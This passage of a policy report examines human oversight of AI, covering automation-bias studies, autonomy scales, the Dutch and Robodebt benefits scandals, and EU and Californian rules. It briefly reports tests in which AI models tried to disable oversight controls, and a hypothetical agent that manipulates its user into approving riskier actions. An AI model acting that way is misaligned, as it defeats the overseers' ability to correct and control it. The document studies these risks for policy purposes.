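Experience helped, but it was not enough to protect people from bad advice. Even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers supplied wrong suggestions far more often than products in clinical use do, and no patient depended on the answers, so the figures do not show how often bad advice misleads people in a real clinic.

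A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a case. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. An official who reviews only the claimants that a fraud score has flagged would similarly miss the cases that the software wrongly left out.

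Training does not solve the problem. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For some of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors reasoned significantly less well than those who saw error-free suggestions. The trial did not measure how much the course helped, since every participant had taken it, but it shows that a trained overseer may still be misled. This matters because Article 14 of the AI Act deals with automation bias mainly by making people aware of it.

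Doctors may also become worse overseers over time. Sánchez reports that specialists at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without the AI. Changes in the mix of patients might explain some of the drop. But if the drop is real, relying on a system can weaken the skill people need to notice its mistakes.

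### A screening programme where shared work succeeded

The best evidence of success also comes from mammography. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software rated each woman's risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms of women rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read those of women rated as high risk.

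Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while two radiologists working without it detected 73.8%. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by about 44%, according to Sánchez.

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more cancers coming to light between screenings, after radiologists had missed them. There were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI-supported programme was not substantially worse. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women received treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them.

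This is an impressive result for combining people and AI, but it is weaker evidence about oversight than it might seem. The successful programme involved less human checking than the standard one, because the software decided which images needed a second radiologist and most went to only one. Gommers and colleagues measured how well the whole programme worked rather than how often radiologists corrected the software.

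Suppose a radiologist working alone rates 800 of 1,000 images correctly. With AI advice, the radiologist is right 90% of the time when the advice is right but only 20% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong about 300 images, the radiologist gets 690 right and would have done better alone. If it is wrong about only 50, the radiologist gets 865 right. The radiologist is equally bad at catching the AI's mistakes in both cases, and the second result is better only because the AI makes fewer mistakes.

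The results of Dratsch's experiment and the Swedish trial are therefore compatible. A good system can make its users more accurate on average while leaving them nearly unable to correct its errors. A regulator who wants to know whether people control a system needs to know how accurate they are when it is wrong, as well as their average accuracy.

### Why some overseers do better

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. They start from the idea that its main aim is to reduce risk, and then ask what a person needs in order to do that.

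| Condition | What it means | How a benefits official might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Managers reverse every decision to keep paying a claimant with a high score |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The official sees a score but not the facts behind it |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | After eight hours of nearly identical files, the official's attention drifts |
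| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | A bonus depends on how many payments the official suspends |

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, and an effective overseer also has the right intentions. A weakness of the definition is that "enough" knowledge means whatever amount lets the person reduce the risk, so nobody can tell from a training plan whether an official has it. But the conditions are useful for working out why oversight failed.

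Lack of power to overrule the system was rarely the problem in these experiments. The recruiters could choose either applicant, the radiologists could ignore the suggested rating, and the doctors did not have to consult ChatGPT. People in real workplaces may have less freedom. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report each time they override a system may stop overriding it, even when they would be right to. Still, the experiments show that giving people the power to overrule a system, which is probably the easiest of the four conditions to write into a law, is not enough to make them use it at the right time.

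Lack of knowledge explains more of the failures. An overseer needs to tell good outputs from bad ones, but can rarely do so from the output alone. Sánchez gives the example of a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers later checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern very hard to notice.

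Feedback could have revealed that pattern, but the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received none. In real hiring, an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Radiologists get more feedback in breast screening, because further tests show whether the women they recall have cancer, and some missed cancers appear later.

The form of the output may matter as well. Software that marks a spot on a mammogram lets a radiologist look at that spot and judge it. To check a suggested rating for the whole image, like those in Dratsch's experiment, the radiologist has to redo most of the work. Sánchez thinks this might explain why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the hypothesis directly. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4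 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little from GPT-4 because they could not tell when to believe it.

Independent information gives people something to compare the output with. If a judge sees a high risk score before reading the file, the score can anchor the judge's view and make evidence that fits it stand out. Some screening programmes avoid this by keeping the human reading separate from the AI's. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her, two or three senior radiologists looked again at the areas it had marked.

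Somebody also has to decide what happens when the person and the AI disagree. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pools several studies of screening programmes. Where AI replaced one of the two radiologists, the programmes found about as many cancers as before, but the change in the number of women recalled for more tests ranged from a slight decrease to a 90% increase. The largest increases came from programmes that recalled a woman if either the radiologist or the AI flagged her scan.

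The role of time is less certain, because none of these experiments compared overseers who had plenty of time with overseers who had little. Time very likely matters, though. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure and exhaustion among the factors that undermine oversight, and someone with 12 seconds for each file cannot form an independent view. The Swedish programme concentrated its radiologists' time for second readings on the images most likely to show cancer.

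Intentions are the hardest condition to check. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who has to prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates, and who may see these goals as conflicting. The participants who put their company first were in much the same position. American judges who detain people despite a recommendation to release them may understand the score but have a different goal, which more training or a clearer screen would not change.

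### Can institutions make oversight better?

The legal scholar Johann Laux replies to critics such as Green that well-designed institutions and testing can improve oversight. On this view, the failures show that organisations have mostly set up oversight badly, and it is too early to conclude that people cannot do it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that supports this. In it, 72 doctors, all with training in AI, worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. The remedy combined a note about how accurate ChatGPT generally is with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the assessments of three other AI models. The doctors who saw these signals scored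 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The doctors had a second source of information that showed them where to look; they did not become better at spotting errors unaided. Because the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, there was no particular reason to expect the other three models to make the same ones. In practice, models might share a mistake, and the traffic light would then be green when the doctor needed a warning. Even so, the trial shows that a fairly cheap change can help, and that automated checks and human oversight can work together.

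Organisations can also change the order of work by having overseers record their own view before the system's output appears, or think about a case for a while before making a final decision. Sterz and colleagues report that forcing people to think first partly counteracts anchoring, but makes them like the system less. A benefits office might also resist this because the system saves little time if officials still assess each claim from scratch.

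The Joint Research Centre reached a similar conclusion about institutions from its own experiment. Its EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for a shift from relying on individual overseers to an integrated system that addresses both human and machine bias. It recommends that organisations monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions and give staff data about their own performance and possible biases. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the AI Act lacks provisions on this kind of organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last.

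Green goes further, proposing that before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to justify that use in writing and provide evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. This might have led someone to test COMPAS before judges used it. The proposal suits public bodies better than private employers, which have no democratic process for approving hiring software, although a regulator could ask them for the same evidence.

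Laux and Green therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both want institutions to take responsibility for oversight, and neither thinks it is enough to put a person next to the machine. They differ mainly on how much to expect from the individual overseer once the institutions have done their part, and the evidence does not settle that yet. The trial with the traffic light is encouraging, but it used written cases rather than real patients.

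### Proving that oversight works

Walter (2023) concludes from the evidence that organisations should use human monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls on legislators to require such proof. The AI Act as it stands requires less. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were professionals who knew that the software might discriminate, understood which characteristics it used, and could overrule it. An employer could plausibly present them as competent overseers under Articles 14 and 26, but they did not prevent the discrimination.

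An auditor could not have learned this from logs alone. In their guidance, some data protection authorities treat very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that the human review is not genuine. But the recruiters disagreed with their software very often, and many American judges do the same with theirs. A high override rate may mean that people are correcting the system's mistakes or adding their own. To distinguish the two, an auditor has to count both the wrong outputs that people correct and the right outputs that they replace with wrong ones.

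Both counts depend on knowing the right answer, which is much easier in breast screening than in hiring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that in hiring it is unclear whether the employer's overseer must accept the provider's idea of a fair result, and that ideas of fairness can change over time. That makes it hard to prove that automation bias distorted a decision, and the paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. Oversight is also likely to be weakest in areas like hiring, because overseers who never learn the right answer cannot improve.

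A strict demand for proof might therefore keep useful software out of hiring and leave applicants with human recruiters whose biases nobody has measured. A more practical rule would credit oversight only with the effects that somebody has demonstrated. Tests with planted errors, like those in Spain's guide, can produce evidence even where the truth about real cases is uncertain. For example, testers could change only the name on an applicant's file from a man's to a woman's, lower the software's score, and see whether the recruiter objects.

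The provider would have to run part of the test before sale to show that its screens and warnings let a competent person notice errors. The deployer would have to repeat it with its own staff and normal caseload, because the provider cannot know how tired the officials in a particular office will be. Smaller deployers might need a regulator or trade body to run the test for them.

Suppose a benefits office plants 50 wrong software recommendations among its ordinary training files, and its officials catch ten. The office may still have good reasons to keep the officials, for instance because claimants want somebody to talk to. But when it assesses the risk of the software, it should assume that about four out of five similar mistakes will reach claimants. If that is too many, the office needs better software or a different use for it. It should not rely on an additional signature to catch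 more mistakes unless a new test shows that it does.

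## Does risk rise with a system's autonomy?

For a given task, a system usually becomes riskier as people hand more control to it, because they catch fewer of its mistakes. But autonomy is a much less reliable guide to which tasks are dangerous. Dutch parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros under a benefits system in which officials made the decisions. A greenhouse controller, by contrast, can run unattended for months and put only a crop at risk.

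### Why ceding control can add risk

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users hand more control to an AI agent. They work at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They rank autonomy on five levels, according to how much of what a program does is decided by the AI model.

| Level | What the AI model decides | What people still decide |
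|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths to follow | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including the tool and the input | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to carry out, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
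| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, since the system is in control |

To connect these levels with risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports about agents. They identified 14 values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each. They reasoned about what could go wrong but did not measure the harm that agents at each level have done.

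Part of the argument that risk rises with autonomy is that errors build up. An agent that works through many steps can base later steps on an earlier mistake, while a model that answers one question can only get that answer wrong. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, independently of the others. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Checking the work every ten steps could stop a mistake from spoiling everything that follows, though it would not make the agent itself more accurate.

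Agents also need access to other systems, and this adds to the danger. If an agent can use its user's bank account to buy things, it can also empty the account. Actions that look safe one at a time may combine to cause harm, and people are less likely to notice this when they supervise the agent less.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents at the top level of autonomy mainly because developers cannot guarantee what such agents will do. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A top-level agent writes and runs its own code, so it could create a security hole that nobody foresaw or override the limits people set.

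They accept that more autonomous agents can help with more tasks and that accurate ones can save more time. But they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. This is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which an agent's helpfulness grows at every level of autonomy. Their position is more convincing if it means that the final step to full autonomy adds more risk than benefit.

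It is also unclear how many products they oppose. Their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, but elsewhere they describe fully autonomous agents as doing this "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents write and run programs, often in an environment that restricts what those programs can reach. The first definition would cover most of these agents, while the second might cover very few.

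### Systems that change their goals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler scale from 1990. A level 1 system achieves the objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. The paper calls an AI system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and lacks responsible human oversight.

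They offer 12 arguments against such systems. Several, including job losses, social bias and blind trust, apply equally to AI that people supervise closely. The argument about changing goals is more specific to autonomous systems. Developers can examine the goal they gave a system before releasing it, but if the system can later replace that goal, the examination gives little assurance, and only continued oversight would reveal the change. This is a separate reason for caution from those of Mitchell and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with what can go wrong while an agent pursues a goal that people chose.

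Scholars disagree about whether AI systems can change their goals in this way. Some philosophers argue that a rational system would never replace its final goal, because doing so would defeat the goal it already has. Adewumi and colleagues reply that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence. They also cite tests by Meinke and colleagues in which leading AI models tried to disable oversight controls. But the researchers had strongly nudged those models to pursue a particular goal, so the tests are better evidence that a model may pursue an assigned goal at the expense of oversight than that it will invent a new one. Undermining oversight to pursue an assigned goal is still alarming, but a system could do this at level 1.

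Adewumi and colleagues write that lethal autonomous weapons at level 2 would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversaw them responsibly. Even in their account, then, danger can arise below level 3, and a system's purpose matters a great deal.

Their statistical evidence is weaker. They point to OECD figures on AI incidents reported in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to more than 600 from February 2023. The rise began a few months after the release of ChatGPT, which then mainly answered questions. More people using AI and more journalists writing about it could explain much of the increase, even if the systems had not become more autonomous.

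### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by what the user does. They imagine a user who asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. The same agent could handle this request in five ways.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
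|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and leads the work | Controls the whole process |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user | Edits the plan or takes over any task |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comments, pauses the work or requests changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval | Approves or rejects |
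| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the activity logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

The model, tools and environment are the same in every row. On this basis, Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design choice separable from capability. A regulator could therefore require more consultation without making the agent any less able. They accept that capability may influence autonomy, so the separation is not complete. A weak agent left to work alone on a difficult request would probably produce a bad report.

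The definition allows other AI agents to count as users, which is awkward for a law about human control. If an agent needs a second agent's approval for every action, the first agent has little autonomy by this definition, even if no person knows what either is doing. Legislators who borrowed the scale would have to specify that only human users count.

### The same agent on both scales

Suppose the user of the collaborator version asks the agent to analyse some employment data, and the agent writes a program and runs it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent is at level 2, the second-lowest, because the user can follow all its work, edit the plan and take over at any time. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, it is at the top level, "fully autonomous", because it creates and runs new code, though it might rank lower if its developer confined the code strictly enough.

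The scales also differ on the greenhouse controller, but in the opposite direction. The controller chooses only among functions that its developers provided, such as opening the vents or watering the plants, so it can't reach Mitchell and colleagues' top level. On the other scale, it is at or near level 5, because the grower leaves it to run alone.

Mitchell and colleagues measure what the software lets the model decide, while Feng and colleagues measure how much the user takes part. A developer could lower the research agent's level on Mitchell's scale by removing its ability to run code, and on Feng's by making it consult the user more. The user's role is the better measure of human control. But code can open a security hole faster than even an attentive collaborator can react, so the ability to run code matters too. A law that set limits for "highly autonomous" agents would have to specify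 which kind of autonomy it meant.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The most important objection to measuring risk by autonomy is that a system's autonomy often has little to do with how much harm it does. From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency used a model to score childcare and housing benefit applications each month and select those most likely to contain errors. Officials, not the model, decided whether people were entitled to benefits. They assessed every selected application by hand, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the agency's own study, which two outside professors checked. The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases.

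Parents had to repay their full benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as an unsigned declaration or a missed payment, according to DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020). Anyone who owed more than €3,000 was automatically labelled as having committed deliberate or serious wrongdoing and could not repay in monthly instalments. An internal investigation found that the label was unjustified in 96% of cases. The automatic labelling needed no AI, since it only compared a debt with a fixed amount.

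A parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), concluded that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed legislators, the tax administration and the courts. The law had no hardship clause, and officials acted against whole groups of parents despite the risk of pursuing people who had obeyed the law. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that the state's use of data to combat fraud had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores had worsened the harm. The Dutch data protection authority had already ruled in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

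However, the model was probably not the main cause of the scandal. Only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it selected are recognised victims. In Dienst Toeslagen's sample of childcare cases, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 selected through another check. This comparison leaves out people the researchers included because they were already recognised victims. The study found no sign that officials treated people more harshly after the model selected them.

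Even the number of recognised victims is uncertain. The finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to a Dutch newspaper's investigation cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

The Dutch case therefore shows that having officials make the decisions gave families very little protection, not that a model with little autonomy ruined thousands of families by itself. The law required officials to send a reminder before they stopped a benefit. In the sample, 221 childcare applicants selected by the model had not fully answered a request for information, and officials reminded only 71 of them. They reminded an even smaller share of the comparison group, 14 of 197.

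### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with much simpler technology. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the government took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. If the figures differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income. The formula averages her income to A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

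The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). Critics had attacked the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but it continued for almost three more years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to cancel all debts based on averaging, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

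Robodebt supports part of the case for limiting autonomy. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* points out that the government had used algorithms to find overpayments before, but this scheme lacked human oversight. Robodebt would be near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. But it would be at the very bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, if it belonged there at all, because it followed a fixed formula and no AI model chose anything. It would probably fall outside the AI Act for the same reason.

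### Comparing like with like

Defenders of autonomy as a measure of risk can reply that these cases compare different things. Their claim is that handing over more control makes a particular use more dangerous, not that every autonomous system is worse than every supervised one. A simple formula separates the two claims:

expected harm = decisions × share that are wrong × share of mistakes nobody catches × damage per mistake

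Autonomy mainly affects the share of mistakes nobody catches. It can also increase the number of decisions, because software works faster than staff. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions with software that is wrong 5% of the time. If officials catch one in five of the 500 mistakes, 400 families suffer, compared with 500 if the office removes the officials. The greenhouse controller might also make 500 uncaught mistakes, but if each wastes only a few cents of heating, the total harm is tiny.

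This reply is good but incomplete. It means that the Dutch and Australian cases are strong evidence against using autonomy to decide which systems are high-risk, but much weaker evidence against making duties stricter as autonomy increases. However, it assumes that the people in the process catch mistakes. An Australian official who had to ask for payslips before raising a debt could have stopped many of the false debts, but one ordered to accept the averaged income would have stopped none.

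### One level for many tasks

A single level also hides differences within a system. The user of a level 4 research agent can choose which actions need approval, so the agent might select its sources freely but stop at every login page. The label "level 4" doesn't show which decisions the agent makes alone. The same is true of a car that brakes by itself but needs its driver's consent to change lanes.

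The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the idea that more automation must mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he treats the two as separate dimensions, so a designer can aim for a high level of both. A phone's camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the subject, sees the picture immediately and can take another. A single scale from human control to automation cannot represent this camera, because it offers a high level of both.

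Risk also depends on other features of an agent. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions, alongside interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. Two agents could work unsupervised for equally long, but one might only be able to read web pages while the other could delete a company's files.

Supporters of scales could respond by rating each task separately. Feng and colleagues' proposal for "autonomy certificates" would partly do this. An outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool, because the tool might change how the agent interacts with its user.

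Rating each function's autonomy separately would help decide what safeguards that function needs. It would help less in deciding whether a whole product is high-risk, because somebody would still have to combine the ratings. Using the highest rating might make a whole phone "highly autonomous" because its camera focuses automatically, while using an average could let a developer offset one dangerous function with many harmless ones.

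### Adding a person to lower the level

Any legal threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If strict duties applied only at level 5, the developer of a level 5 agent could avoid them by adding a screen that asks the user to click "approve" before the agent spends money, which would drop the agent to level 4. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to generate revenue is about as risky as a level 5 agent that can do so alone.

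The approval may also become less meaningful over time. Feng and colleagues worry that users will lose interest and approve everything. An agent whose objectives conflict with its user's might exploit this by gradually persuading the user to accept riskier actions. Some users misunderstand their role from the start. In a study that Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

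An independent test could make the threshold harder to game. In the "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user gives it increasing help until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level.

However, this test would not detect the added screen. An agent that waits for a click would fail the first round, pass the next one and earn a level 4 rating, even if the user clicked without thinking. The test could also underrate the autonomy of unreliable agents. An agent that often fails alone would need more help to pass and would therefore get a lower level, even if its developer sells it to run unattended. The danger depends on how much supervision an agent actually gets, but the test measures how much help it needs, which brings capability back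 into a measure that was supposed to exclude it.

A better test would include harmful actions among those that ordinary users are asked to approve, and count how many of the harmful ones they reject. Spain's guide to the AI Act recommends a similar exercise with deliberate errors. The test would measure human control directly, but it would take far more work than assigning a level, and regulators would have to repeat it for different groups of users.

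### When people are the greater danger

Limiting autonomy can increase risk if the machine is better at the task than the person who supervises it. In pooled experiments, adding a person tended to worsen results on tasks where AI alone outperforms people. Flint likewise became worse at finding defective water pipes because it returned to human judgment. Feng and colleagues accept that involving the user might sometimes lower the quality of an agent's work, such as when the information is too complex for the user to understand. They think a level 5 agent may also be justifiable in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

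Some supporters of fully autonomous AI hope it could compensate for human error and irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should always keep some control, and cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading towards North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems.

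In this example, a single uncaught error could have started a nuclear war. A machine can perform better than people on average and still be too dangerous to run unsupervised if its rare mistakes are catastrophic. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is right most of the time, which can make its next mistake harder to catch.

The people in 1980 could check other warning systems, though. Someone who saw only the faulty screen might have believed it. The example supports giving people independent information and time to use it, but offers little support for making them approve outputs they cannot check.

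In reply to the argument that people slow machines down, Adewumi and colleagues also say that removing people from a process makes them redundant and deprives them of a sense of value. This may be a good reason to keep people in some jobs, but it concerns the workers' welfare and personal autonomy. It does not show that their presence makes anyone else safer, and a patient could reasonably prefer a more accurate machine.

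People can keep control of a system without taking part in each decision. A hospital could let an accurate system work alone while doctors audit a sample of its results, compare them with later diagnoses and switch it off if its performance drops. Before allowing this, a regulator would need evidence that the system does better than the staff under normal working conditions, including on the rare cases where mistakes do the most damage.

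### Three reasons for stronger safeguards

In November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisors and its advisory group on ethics took a broader approach. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments", while lower-risk applications may progress more rapidly. According to DG Humana's report of the Commission's news page, it is unusual for the two groups to issue a joint statement.

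The word "or" means that any one of the three features is enough. High autonomy is therefore a reason for concern by itself, but a system with low autonomy can still be high-risk. If a benefits office had a nominal reviewer sign off on its fraud scores, the software would be less autonomous but still high-risk, because a family that had lost its home would still find that hard to reverse.

The advisers also refer to "deployments" rather than systems. This fits the idea that autonomy depends partly on how people set up a system, and that the same agent may need more safeguards in one office than in another. They want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on its developers, which would help regulators check a company's claim that people remain in charge. They also call for reporting incidents and learning from near misses, which could eventually provide the evidence on autonomy and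 harm that Mitchell and colleagues lacked.

Their advice is not law, and the abstract does not define "highly autonomous" or explain what to do when the three features call for different treatment. The greenhouse controller could progress rapidly as a lower-risk application, but it would need stronger testing because it is also highly autonomous. Requiring only safeguards in proportion to the possible loss, such as an alarm and a temperature limit, would be sensible. The research agent is harder to classify, because it is highly autonomous if judged by whether it writes and runs its own code, but not if judged by how closely its user works with it.

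## Would capability be a better basis for the rules?

Capability is a better basis than use for rules on the most powerful general-purpose AI models, because people can put them to uses that no legislator listed. Capability is a poor basis for deciding which hiring, credit or benefits tools are high-risk, since very simple software can do serious harm in those areas. The AI Act already uses capability to classify models, but not to classify high-risk systems.

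### The EU's test for models

The same general-purpose AI model might power both a tutoring app and a tool that ranks job applicants. Article 6 classifies the two finished systems by their intended purposes, while a separate chapter of the Act covers the model. Providers of these models generally have to document them and give information about them to the companies that build on them.

Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have stricter duties. They must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses to society at large, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under Article 51 as it stood after the July 2026 amendment (European Commission, *Article 51*), a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

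Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token of text (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The provider could still argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

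The amendment left the threshold unchanged. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold", and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page shows that legislators wanted to supplement it with capability benchmarks.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these include the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computation, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. They also include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's level of autonomy. The Commission says autonomy or the use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation.

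Here autonomy is a property the model has before any customer decides how closely to supervise it. The Commission would be judging what the model could do alone, which is a question about capability.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Providers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess. One is loss of control, which the Code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The others are harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

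Loss of control is a failure of human control, but the Code requires providers to assess the risk mainly by a model's capabilities. They must define risk tiers by what a model can do and evaluate the model against them. This makes sense for a risk that should never occur, since a provider cannot wait to count the cases in which people failed to shut a model down.

The Code also makes people inside the company answerable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that this management works. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power.

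### California's combination of compute and oversight

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also starts with a computation threshold. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results. Most of the duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

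Human oversight enters through the definition of a catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
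- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The absence of oversight helps define one of the harms that developers have to plan for, but it does not decide which models the law covers. If criminals used a model to attack a power grid and closely directed every step, the attack might fall outside the second category because people were supervising it, even though it would do the same damage as an unsupervised attack. The law does not define "meaningful", so a developer could also argue about how much supervision is enough.

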